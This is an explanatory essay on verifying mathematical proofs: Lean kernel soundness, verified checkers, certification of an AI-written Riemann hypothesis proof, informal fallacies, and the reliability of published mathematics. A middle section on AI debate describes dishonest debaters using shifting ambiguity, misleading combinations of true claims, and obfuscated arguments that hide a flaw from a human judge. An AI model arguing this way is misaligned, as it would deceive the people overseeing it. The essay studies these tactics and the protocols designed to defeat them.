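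The second complaint is that Lean's kernel does too much. Set theory and simple type theory start from a few principles, and their users derive everything else, including recursive functions and data types. The derivations are tedious, but they happen outside the kernel, so a mistake in one cannot create a contradiction. Lean builds many of these features into its kernel, and the Collatz bug was in one of them. Paulson grants that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. For people who care most about soundness, he recommends the proof assistants HOL Light and HOL4, which have smaller kernels, or Candle, a version of HOL Light with a proof of its own correctness.

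De Moura published the postmortem two days after Paulson's essay and drew the opposite conclusion about proof terms. Some people had suggested restricting the programs that a Lean file can run, to keep malformed definitions from reaching the kernel. De Moura calls this misguided, because an attacker could write the compiled files directly or tamper with the computer's memory. The kernel has to reject bad input itself, running in its own process. It can do this because a proof term is a separate object that one program can build and another can check.

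Soon after Paulson wrote, new evidence made a second checker look considerably more useful. Nanoda caught every bug that Selsam's search found, so it would have stopped a false proof that relied on any one of them. No such proof had fooled anyone yet, so Paulson's historical remark more or less stands.

Paulson's case for small kernels is stronger, and people working on Lean have been moving in that direction by simplifying the kernel's logic. Breitner also wrote a tool that constructs every kind of inductive type in Lean, the family of definitions that includes the faulty one, from five basic types and proves that the results behave as they should. This is very close to the derivation work that Paulson says Lean's designers avoided.

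When a proof comes from an unknown author or an AI system, a proof term lets anyone check it with a kernel of their choosing, without running the author's code alongside it. A small kernel alone doesn't provide this advantage.

### Checkers that come with a proof

Running several kernels lowers the risk from bugs but cannot rule out a bug they all share. A more ambitious remedy is to prove that a kernel never accepts a false proof.

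Breitner started on this in late July with a checker that justified each step. Whenever it found that an expression e had type t, it also proved, in a small built-in version of set theory, that the set interpreting e belongs to the set interpreting t. This is the relationship that Werner's model preserves. The prototype handled a sizable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow to be practical.

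Its successor, con-leche, relies on a single proof made in advance that covers everything it will ever check, so it does not need to justify each step as it runs. According to De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, this proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, constructed along the lines of Carneiro's, and so cannot contain a proof of "False". Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, with roughly 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

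The proof that con-leche is correct assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent, and Gödel's theorem makes some such assumption unavoidable. The argument is also somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked this proof, and a kernel bug could have let a faulty proof through. This would do harm only if con-leche had a real mistake and the kernel bug affected the proof in exactly the place that would hide the mistake. That seems much less likely than an ordinary programming error.

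Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and on the supporting code that runs with every Lean program, and the "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem showed that compiled code can be wrong. So Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust, producing a second checker called con-ron. Rust has a different compiler, which is very unlikely to have the same bug. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. Lean now comes with both checkers as well as nanoda and lean4lean, and a single command runs them all.

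None of these proofs covers the processor. The protection against faulty hardware is to repeat the check on other machines.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

The new tools were soon tested publicly on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where the zeta function equals zero. It says that every zero, apart from the well-understood ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, is a complex number with real part 1/2. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof consisting of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. The statement goes through the Xena Project's four questions in turn.

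Confirming that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis was unusually easy, because Alpöge's theorem uses the definition in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had carefully examined. Their examination would have meant little if the copy of Mathlib used in the check had been altered, so Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, compared all 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official ones and found them identical, byte for byte.

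To answer the second question, Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, used Anthropic's Claude Code to compile the proof. All 175,187 modules (the separate files of code) compiled without an error. Dozens of other people compiled the proof and got the same exported file. A random hardware fault is very unlikely to have produced identical exports on all their machines.

To answer the third question, volunteers wrote a separate file that stated the Riemann hypothesis and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement. An axiom audit showed that the proof used only the three standard axioms.

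The fourth question took the most computing. The checkers worked from an exported file of about 62 gigabytes or from the compiled modules. The export was inert data, so any malicious code in the original files could not interfere with the kernels that read it. By the evening of November 20, Sutherland had these results:

| Checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Official kernel, module by module | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
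| Official kernel, on the exported proof | Still running |
| nanoda | Accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | Accepted the exported proof in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, module by module | Accepted all 175,187 modules, five of them only after Sutherland raised a step limit |
| con-leche and con-ron, versions supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | Declined to give a verdict |

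In the last row, the older versions of con-leche and con-ron stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof because it contains one type definition they did not support. By the joint statement the next day, the official kernel, con-ron and several third-party checkers had also checked the exported proof.

The communities could certify the proof in about a day because nobody had to follow the argument. They end their statement by looking forward to the work of explaining the proof's new ideas.

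### Why length matters so little

Con-leche accepted 1,468,418 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) in this proof. If human referees had checked them instead, with an independent one-in-a-million chance of missing an error in each, the chance of at least one missed error would be about 77%. Lightman and colleagues multiplied probabilities in the same way to score a model's prose solutions, and this method makes long arguments seem very unlikely to be correct.

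The multiplication doesn't apply to a formal proof, because its steps don't carry separate risks. The same kernel checks every step by the same rules. If the logic, the kernel, the compiler and the hardware are working correctly, every step it accepts is valid, and a million more steps would add nothing new to trust.

Length still has some effect. A longer proof is likely to use more of the kernel's features, so it has more chances to hit an unknown bug by accident. It can also become too large for the tools. De Moura warns that the current way of exporting proofs to other kernels will not scale to the libraries of a billion lines or more that people are now proposing. But someone deliberately looking for a kernel bug doesn't need a long proof, as Gopinathan's short proof of "False" showed.

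How much people have to read depends on the statement, not the proof. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line of Lean using Mathlib's definitions. The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to state. According to a Xena Project post, the statement proved by the company Axiom's AI system relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. The post's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

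## How can every step look right in natural language and the conclusion be false?

The soundness theorem relies on an exact language, explicit assumptions, a full context on every line and a stated rule for every step. An argument in ordinary language can break any of these conditions even when every sentence looks right.

### Five short arguments

A word can change its meaning partway through:

> Anything closed is not open. The real number line is closed. Therefore the real number line is not open.

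The first sentence is true of doors and shops, and the second is true in topology, where a set is closed if it contains every point that its members come arbitrarily close to, and open if every member has some room around it inside the set. The real line meets both definitions, so the conclusion is false. The inference has a valid form, and the clerk with the sheet of rules would pass it because "closed" matches "closed". But the argument isn't written in an exact language, and no single interpretation makes both premises true, as with the two textbook conventions about whether zero is a natural number.

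The next argument leaves out a condition:

> Let a = 1 and b = 1. Since a = b, we have a² = ab. Subtract b² from both sides to get a² − b² = ab − b², and factor to get (a − b)(a + b) = (a − b)b. Cancel a − b to get a + b = b. Therefore 2 = 1.

Every line before the cancellation is true, and the last one amounts to 0 = 0. We may cancel a common factor only if it is not zero, and here the factor is 1 − 1. People cancel so often that they stop thinking about this condition. Mathlib's cancellation theorem takes as an input a proof that the factor is not zero, so a Lean author would have to prove that 1 − 1 ≠ 0 to cancel.

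Assumptions can leak out of the part of the argument they belong to. Here is a correct proof that there are infinitely many primes:

> Suppose there are only finitely many primes. Multiply them all together and add 1 to get N. No prime on the list divides N, because each leaves a remainder of 1. So N has no smaller prime factor and must itself be prime. But N is bigger than every prime on the list, which is a contradiction.

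Many students wrongly conclude from Euclid's proof of the infinitude of primes that multiplying the first few primes and adding 1 always gives a prime. One counterexample is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031, which is 59 × 509. The proof shows that such a number is prime only under the assumption that the list contains every prime. A formal proof would state that assumption on the same line. In prose, writers usually introduce an assumption with "suppose" but rarely mark where it ends. They can also drop an assumption without saying so, as when a calculation that begins with "let x be positive" ends by substituting x = −3.

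Then there is the gap that an author covers with "clearly":

> Mark some points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line. One point leaves the disk in 1 piece, two points cut it into 2, three into 4, four into 8 and five into 16. Clearly, each new point doubles the number of pieces. So six points can cut it into 32.

Chords joining six points on a circle divide it into at most 31 regions. The word "clearly" replaces a proof, and readers accept it because authors mostly use it for steps that are true and easy. A clerk checking each line against formal rules would have stopped there, because the line cites no rule.

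The last argument is the ancient paradox of the heap:

> A million grains of sand make a heap. If you take one grain from a heap, you still have a heap. So 999,999 grains make a heap, and so do 999,998, and so on down to a single grain.

Each of the 999,999 inferences is valid, so checking them one by one finds no error. The second premise says that taking a grain from a heap leaves a heap. If we define a heap as at least 100 grains, this is false, because taking a grain from a heap of 100 leaves 99. Any other exact definition that counts a million grains as a heap, but not one grain, also makes the premise false somewhere. English supplies no such definition, so we can't point to the number where the premise fails, and anyone translating the argument into a formal language has to choose one.

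Philosophers still disagree about why the heap argument fails. On one account, each statement of the form "if n grains make a heap, so do n − 1" is almost true, and the small shortfalls add up over 999,999 uses. Whether or not this account is right about heaps, it accurately describes what happens when premises are only probable.

### How uncertainty adds up

A statement's uncertainty is the probability that it is false. In a valid argument, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. This theorem is associated with the philosopher Ernest Adams, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Patrick Suppes was the first to prove it, in 1966.

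Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, explains the theorem with a matchbox. The box has length 1, and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8 represent the probabilities of two premises. The matches measure 1.7 together, so they must overlap by at least 0.7 when placed lengthwise in the box. The overlap represents the probability that both premises are true. A conclusion that follows validly from them is true whenever they both are, so its probability is also at least 0.7. Its uncertainty is therefore at most 0.3, the sum of the premises' uncertainties, 0.1 and 0.2. We can repeat the argument for more premises.

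The theorem also covers steps that may not be valid. If we are only 99% sure that a step's conclusion is true when its premises are, we can add "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion" to the list of premises, with an uncertainty of 1%.

With ten premises that are each 95% likely to be true, the theorem guarantees that the conclusion is at least 50% likely. If the premises are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 200 premises at 99% each, the uncertainties add up to 2, so the theorem guarantees nothing, and the chance that all the premises are true is only about 13% if they are independent. The conclusion may be true even if a premise is false, so 60% and 13% are lower bounds on its probability. But a reader who checked 200 steps and was rightly 99% sure of each would have little reason, from the checking alone, to believe the result.

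In general, this bound is the best possible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, if the premises are consistent and the argument needs every one of them, some assignment of probabilities makes the conclusion's uncertainty equal to the sum of the premises' uncertainties. But if the argument has some redundancy, a tighter bound holds. Suppose I can get to work if the road is open and either my car or my bicycle is usable. The road is open with probability 10/11, and each vehicle is usable with probability 9/11. Adding the three uncertainties gives a bound of 1/11 + 2/11 + 2/11 = 5/11.

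In 1975, Adams and Levine proved a tighter bound that weights each premise. A premise's weight is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set of premises that includes it and whose removal makes the argument invalid. The road premise has weight 1, because the argument fails without it. The car and bicycle premises have weight 1/2 each, because the argument fails only if we remove both. With these weights, the bound falls to 3/11.

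### Likelihood does not chain

Adams's theorem applies only to valid arguments, and much everyday reasoning about likelihood isn't valid. Suppose a town of 1,000 people has 10 teachers and 90 pupils, and 100 people are now in the school: 9 of the teachers, all 90 pupils and the caretaker.

> A teacher is very likely to be in the school. Someone in the school is very likely to be a pupil. Therefore a teacher is very likely to be a pupil.

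Both premises are right, with a probability of 0.9 in each case. The probability that a teacher is a pupil is 0.

Edgington gives two examples that show how hard it is to judge an inference by its wording. If Mary is 90% likely to get a higher mark than John in a test, and John is 80% likely to get a higher mark than Sue, then Mary must be at least 70% likely to get a higher mark than Sue. But if Mary is 90% likely to beat John in a tennis tournament where everyone plays everyone, and John is 80% likely to beat Sue, Mary's chance of beating Sue could still be anything, even 0%, because "beats", unlike "gets a higher mark than", is not transitive.

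Adams (1965), in *The Logic of Conditionals*, had already argued that the usual logical treatment of "if … then" leads to fallacies when we apply it to ordinary conditionals. The argument about the teachers is one such fallacy when we take "if A, then B" to mean that B is very likely given A.

If a statement follows from some assumptions, it still follows when we add more. The soundness theorem depends on this property, but likelihood lacks it, because a probability can drop to zero when we learn one more fact. The 90% figure for pupils applies when we know only that a person is in the school, but by that point in the argument we also know that the person is a teacher. Each step is correct given the information it uses, and the mistake is to drop the earlier information when moving to the next step.

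### Faults that lie between the steps

A more careful reader would catch the division by zero and the unsupported "clearly" at the lines where they occur, and would also catch the leaked assumption if they kept track of which assumptions are in force. But the errors in the school argument and the real-line argument are in how the steps fit together. Checking each step more carefully would not expose the first error, because each probability is right, or the second, if the reader takes each sentence in the sense that makes it true.

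Barnes and Christiano saw faults of this kind in 2020, while testing debate as a way to supervise AI systems. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge who knows less than they do. Each debater breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the debate moves to one of these. This repeats until the dispute is simple enough for the judge to settle. In their experiments, which *Debate update* describes, people played the debaters and argued mostly about physics problems.

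Dishonest debaters would make an ambiguous statement early and later claim whichever meaning suited them. Barnes and Christiano addressed this with cross-examination. With an AI debater, one can save a copy at the moment it makes a statement and question the copy later. The copy has no information about which part of the argument was later challenged, so it can't tailor its answer. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

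Dishonest debaters also made claims that were each correct but together misleading. The honest side could challenge only one claim at a time, and no single claim was wrong. So the rules added one more claim that either side could dispute, about which answer the other claims supported.

In a formal language, each term has a fixed definition, and the inference from the claims to the conclusion is a line that someone has to justify. In prose, a reward model that reads all the earlier steps before scoring a new one can detect some shifts in meaning and some unjustified inferences. But it has to judge whether the whole text is coherent, with no rule for deciding which earlier sentences matter.

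### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An author can believe every statement in their book and still be sure it contains a mistake. Philosophers call this the paradox of the preface. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters can create the same situation deliberately, and they call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false and that the argument must therefore contain an error, but neither can find it.

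Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that the number is not prime, without revealing its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that it is prime by picking a number X and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, other than RSA-2048 itself. At least one of these claims must be false. An honest debater who could always tell which one could keep narrowing the range until they found a factor, but factoring a number this size is far too hard for either side. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the ranges, and almost every claim the judge checks will be true.

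A second example needs only modus ponens and works for any false statement F. An arguer chooses a statement A that seems about 50% likely, and asserts both A and A → F. Together they imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of the two is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The arguer then defends each of them in the same way. To defend a statement S, the arguer chooses a new statement B and asserts B → S and (B → S) → S. If S is true, both of these are true. If S is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B.

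After ten rounds, the argument rests on 1,024 statements. Exactly one of them is false, and every inference is valid. Someone who picks a statement at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the false one, and no method does better without determining whether A, B and the rest are true.

A judge who could check all 1,024 statements would not need a debate. The problem arises when an argument is too long to check in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why such arguments are hard to avoid. An AI system may reach an answer by a short computation of its own, but a version made of steps that a person can judge may be too long to write out.

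Honest arguments can look just like obfuscated ones. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest arguments about physics as trees, and less than half of each tree contained around 30 claims. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, and they doubted that people could judge their confidence that precisely. Even if people could, Adams's bound guarantees only that a conclusion resting on 30 claims, each 99% probable, is at least 70% probable.

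Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so the evidence that the problem is common consists of worked examples rather than a measured rate. Even so, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate (2025)* lists a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments among the requirements for showing that a system trained by debate is safe.

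### Prover-estimator debate

In the original form of debate, the honest side had to point to the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, removed this requirement. One AI system, the prover, argues for an answer. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities. It begins with a probability for the main claim, and each round then goes like this:

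1. The prover breaks the current claim into subclaims. It also states whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
3. The rules work out what these imply for the current claim and compare the result with the estimator's earlier probability. The prover gains if the two differ in the direction it predicted and loses if they differ in the other direction.
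4. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim.

In the last round, a human judge decides the remaining claim. The payoffs depend on how the estimator's probability compares with the verdict, and they are zero-sum between the prover and the estimator.

Hiding a flaw no longer helps the prover, because the estimator doesn't have to find it, only to spread its doubt sensibly across the subclaims. Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true and the main claim no chance, which is consistent. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides a flaw among ten subclaims again, the error shrinks to about one point.

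*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares checking such an argument to reviewing one giant Python function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even the person who wrote it may not know where they are, so a reviewer can reasonably doubt it without pointing to a specific line.

The guarantee for honest provers depends on a condition called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the answer to the main claim changes with probability at most ρε. If the main claim is true only if all q of its subclaims are, ρ equals q, which is Adams's bound again. If the main claim is that most published studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do, then ρ is only 4, however many studies there are, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority.

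Without stability, a dishonest estimator could defeat a true argument. Suppose a claim rests on 100 subclaims, all true and all necessary. The estimator can claim that exactly one is false but that it doesn't know which. It then assigns each subclaim a probability of 99%, which is almost right, but assigns the main claim 0% when it is actually true. The prover can gain very little from these small errors in the subclaims.

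Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in a debate with d levels of subclaims, an honest prover with a ρ-stable argument can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. They also prove that for any prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to roughly 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover therefore does best by answering correctly. The second result does not need stability, so an unstable argument can keep an honest prover from winning but can't help a dishonest one.

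The result also assumes that the prover knows the right answer to every subclaim it might face, that the human verdicts at the end are right, and that the estimator has access to the same abilities as the prover. Irving acknowledged in the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the result would not hold for a much stronger prover. The computation the estimator needs grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round, so the number of subclaims must stay small. The proof shows that a good estimator exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it, because the procedure in the proof requires the true answers.

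The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because it defined stability using conditional instead of marginal probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and coauthored the corrected version of July 2026. The acknowledgments also thank Lean for not accepting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

### Fragile and robust arguments

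Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes wrote that the protocol does not solve the examples from 2020. The stability requirement excludes arguments in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step to be correct. Brown-Cohen and Irving had shown that a stable version of an argument exists when there is enough independent evidence, but left open how often such evidence exists in practice and whether a human judge could tell that it was independent.

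In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the three researchers who corrected the theorem, now working with Brown-Cohen, replace the estimator with an opponent that has a simpler job. The prover lists its subclaims and states which are true. The opponent can win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise it picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities it calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

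Suppose the prover claims that two thirds of the papers in a field support some assumption, when no more than half do. Then it must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers it lists as supporting, so a random pick finds a misdescribed one with probability at least 1/4. If the prover claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single false one could overturn the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, a prover who relies on such a narrow majority loses.

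Each round keeps the debate on a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ, so a debate with d rounds catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The judge can repeat the debate until the chance of missing the error is small. With 99 subclaims per round and five rounds, the full argument has about 9.5 billion final claims. If ρ is 4, about one debate in 1,000 would catch the error, so a few thousand debates would be enough. If every subclaim is necessary, ρ is 99, and repeating the debate takes no less work than checking every final claim.

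This version improves on prover-estimator debate because it works for every individual question rather than on average, and because each side's honest strategy is best whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. For formal proofs, the PCP theorem gets around this kind of limit by turning the rules of the system into equations. This requires written rules, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could write down such rules for human judgment.

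Early experimental results are discouraging. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long reading passages. The debates consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning, and the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training by gradual adjustment can learn. However, their model had only one billion parameters, and before training it sometimes failed even to give a valid probability. They also trained the estimator to match a stronger model's verdicts rather than to win the game. The results show that the theory doesn't automatically hold in practice, but they are weak evidence about what larger models would do.

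None of this helps if the human judge makes systematic mistakes. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists as an open problem whether an estimator can stop a prover from steering the debate toward questions that people tend to get wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest dividing the work between formal proof and debate according to how fragile an argument is. Debaters would have to prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, because a single bad step invalidates a proof and a machine can check every step. They would debate claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence, where a few mistakes do little harm.

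## If informal checking guarantees nothing, why are most published theorems true?

One bad step invalidates a proof, and even careful people sometimes miss bad steps. Yet mathematicians have built on each other's informal proofs for centuries, and most of the results have held up. To explain why, we first have to say what an informal proof is. Philosophers disagree about that, mainly because they disagree about how informal proofs relate to formal ones.

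### What is an informal proof?

According to what philosophers call the standard view, an argument is a rigorous proof if and only if someone could in principle convert it into a formal proof. Burgess and De Toffoli state this view in nearly these words in *What is Mathematical Rigor?*, then discuss its weakness.

The best argument for the view comes from how mathematicians settle disputes. If a reader asks why a step follows, the author breaks it into smaller steps, and they continue until nothing is left to dispute. Logicians have shown that the smallest steps reduce to axioms and rules. Avigad (2020) defends the view in *Reliability of mathematical inference* and points to experience with proof assistants. Unless they doubt the published proof, people who set out to formalize a theorem wonder how long it will take, not whether it is possible.

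But "in principle" is too permissive. A clever enough translator could "convert" a bad proof of a true theorem into a formal proof by replacing the bad part with a new argument, so the view needs some limit on what the translator may add.

The account in Hamami's *Mathematical Rigor and Proof* (2019) requires that translating a rigorous proof into a formal one be routine. On this account, a mathematical education gives readers a stock of theorems and procedures. When readers see a phrase like "by induction on n", they apply a procedure that expands one step into several smaller ones, and they repeat this until every step is familiar. The main objection is that proofs don't seem to work like this. The philosopher Michael Detlefsen, whom Avigad quotes, observes that authors rarely present proofs in a way that makes formalization routine, yet the rigor of these proofs is clear to other mathematicians.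 Hamami concedes that evidence about how mathematicians really judge rigor could count against the account.

Jody Azzouni made a weaker claim in 2004, that an informal proof indicates that a formal one exists without showing the reader how to write it. This would explain why mathematicians agree so readily about which proofs are correct, even though most of them can't list the axioms of set theory. But it is unclear how a text can indicate something that neither its author nor its readers have ever seen. In later work, Azzouni suggested that mathematicians take large steps at once by using "inference packages" that we may be unable to describe formally.

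Tanswell, in *A problem with the dependence of informal proofs on formal proofs*, raises a different problem for Azzouni, arguing that each informal proof has too many formal counterparts. We could formalize the textbook proof about even numbers in Lean or in set theory, with a + b or b + a as the witness. If the textbook proof is correct because of a formal proof, it is unclear which one.

Yehuda Rav rejects the whole approach. A proof usually states that one thing follows from another, and readers have to work out why from the meanings of the terms and their knowledge of the subject. Rav thinks no formal system captures this. The mathematician William Thurston similarly argued in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that mathematics is reliable mainly because people think critically about ideas, not because they check formal arguments.

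The strongest evidence for this view is that mathematicians keep finding new proofs of theorems they have already proved. They have published more than 200 proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about square numbers and remainders, which would make little sense if a proof were only a certificate. Avigad agrees that proofs convey more than correctness, but objects that "meaning" and "understanding" are names for what we are trying to explain. And if rigor had nothing to do with formal proof, it would be hard to explain why informal proofs can be formalized whenever someone makes the effort. That reply has become stronger in 2026, now that AI systems have formalized some of the longest proofs in mathematics.

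### Why long proofs are not hopelessly fragile

Avigad thinks much of the resistance to the standard view comes from a real problem. Even an elementary fact about numbers can take thousands of steps to derive from the axioms of set theory. Small risks of error add up, as they do with uncertain premises, so a reader with a 1% chance of misjudging each step has only about a 37% chance of judging 100 steps correctly. Informal proofs leave out most of the steps, which seems to make the problem worse.

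A reader of an informal proof judges whether a correct formal proof exists, and one can exist even if the text contains errors. If a lemma is slightly misstated and the fix is minor, mathematicians still credit the paper with the theorem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a proof has 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and that 19 out of 20 errors are easy to repair. The proof has about a 37% chance of containing no errors, but about a 95% chance of containing none that are hard to repair.

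Avigad describes several habits that make errors easier to find and repair. One is to build proofs out of modules. A lemma has a precise statement, and the rest of the proof relies only on that statement. A reader can therefore check the lemma separately, and if its proof is flawed, a new one can replace it without changing the rest of the argument.

Mathematicians also tend to state lemmas as generally as possible. This makes false lemmas easier to refute, although a more general claim is also more likely to be false. For example, (ab)² = a²b² holds for ordinary numbers. Suppose an author claims it for every group, a group being a collection of operations that we can combine and undo, such as the symmetries of a shape. Let a and b be two different reflections of an equilateral triangle. Doing either one twice changes nothing, so a²b² changes nothing. Doing one and then the other rotates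 the triangle by a third of a turn, so (ab)² rotates it by two thirds of a turn. A reader can therefore refute the claim without reading its proof.

The last main source of reliability Avigad identifies is redundancy. If there are three independent ways to establish a claim and each has a 25% chance of failing, the chance that they all fail is 1 in 64. Authors often mention a second way to prove something, and experienced readers can often think of one themselves. Redundancy also turns Tanswell's objection into a point in favor of reliability, because an informal proof with many formal counterparts has many ways to be right.

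The philosopher Brendan Larvor replied in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference* (2022) that these habits would make proofs reliable whatever a proof is, so they don't favor the standard view. Larvor also argues that translating a proof into a formal language takes creativity, rather than just filling in what the author left out. Larvor's criticism of the philosophical conclusion seems right, but it doesn't undermine Avigad's explanation of reliability. It arguably makes that explanation more useful, since people on both sides can accept it.

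The weak point is the assumption that the proofs and readers are independent. If three proofs cite the same false lemma, all three fail, and three readers with the same training may overlook the same gap.

### How often are published proofs wrong?

Hardly anyone has counted the errors in published mathematics papers. Lamport (2022), in *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, used 84 reviews that the algebraist George Bergman had written for *Mathematical Reviews*. Bergman read the papers closely, unlike most reviewers for that publication. Lamport counted only errors that seemed serious, leaving out typos and mistakes that were easy to correct.

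Of the 84 papers, 28 (a third) contained a serious error, but only 11 (about one in eight) contained a false result. Eight of the first 51 papers had false results, two of them because they relied on other papers among the eight.

The sample is small and not random, and it covers only one reviewer's specialty, ring theory. Lamport also had to guess what each author had believed to tell errors from typos. When he reclassified the first 51 reviews about 25 years later, he got the same total, but only by resolving a borderline case to match. Bergman may also have missed some errors. Still, the figures suggest that most published theorems are true. They give much weaker support to the claim that most have been proved correctly in print.

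### Structured proofs

Lamport, a computer scientist, has long argued that mathematicians could avoid many of these errors without writing fully formal proofs. *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (Lamport, 2011) recommends writing a proof as a numbered list in which every step has its own justification. If a justification is complicated, it becomes a numbered list too, so step 2 might have substeps 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3. Each list ends with a step explaining why the steps above it establish the goal.

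Lamport's example is a four-sentence proof from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus* that a function whose derivative is positive throughout an interval is increasing there. The proof begins with two points a < b in the interval. By the Mean Value Theorem, the function's average slope between a and b equals its derivative at some point between them.

Rewriting the proof as a list reveals three omissions. The interval might contain only one point, so we can't always choose two. Spivak never explains why it is enough to consider a and b. And the Mean Value Theorem requires the function to be continuous, which follows from an earlier theorem that he doesn't cite. A mathematician would fix all three without noticing, but Spivak was writing for first-year students.

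The numbering also limits where an assumption can be used. A step may not cite a substep from another branch of the proof if that branch made its own assumption. This would stop a reader of Euclid's proof from carrying its temporary assumption, that there are finitely many primes, into the rest of an argument.

Lamport reports that writing a structured proof exposed an error in a well-known topology textbook's proof of the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem, a result about comparing the sizes of infinite sets. Another mathematician tried to find the same error this way and failed. Lamport asked to see the attempt, and the mathematician found the error while typing it up, after several hours of work. Lamport concludes that structure makes it possible to eliminate errors but doesn't guarantee it. The author still decides when a step is obvious enough to need no further proof.

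SciLogs' *Leslie Lamport thinks your proofs are bad* relays the counterargument that a good theorem has "structural stability", so one error in the proof won't bring it down, just as one broken window won't bring down a building. This is close to Avigad's view. But as SciLogs points out, mathematicians whose theorems turned out to be false presumably also thought they understood the overall structure.

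### What formalization has found

In 2011, Lamport expected it would take decades before a machine-checked proof was as easy to write as a careful informal one. AI has shortened that time, and it is now possible to check very large parts of the literature by machine.

The biggest test so far is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's AI agents and staff produced a complete Lean version in 24 days. Most of the errors they found were minor, such as typos, wrong table entries and missing hypotheses. But they had to make 34 notable departures from the published record, about one every 440 pages.

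The most serious problem was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps show that the list is complete. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the 1986 proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is still true, and the formal proof reaches it by a different route, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe in an accompanying paper, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. This illustrates what Avigad means by modularity. Other parts of the classification relied on the theorem for 40 years, and its flawed proof did not invalidate them because they needed only its statement to be true.

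Sometimes the printed statement itself is wrong. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a separate project working toward the same classification, found a mistake in Bertram Huppert's standard textbook on finite groups. The book states a theorem of Leonard Dickson's that lists all the subgroups of the groups PSL(2, pᶠ). One entry has two divisibility conditions, and the book puts a factor d in the wrong one. Taken literally, the book's list leaves out a six-element subgroup of PSL(2, 9). So the theorem as printed is false, although the one Dickson proved is true.

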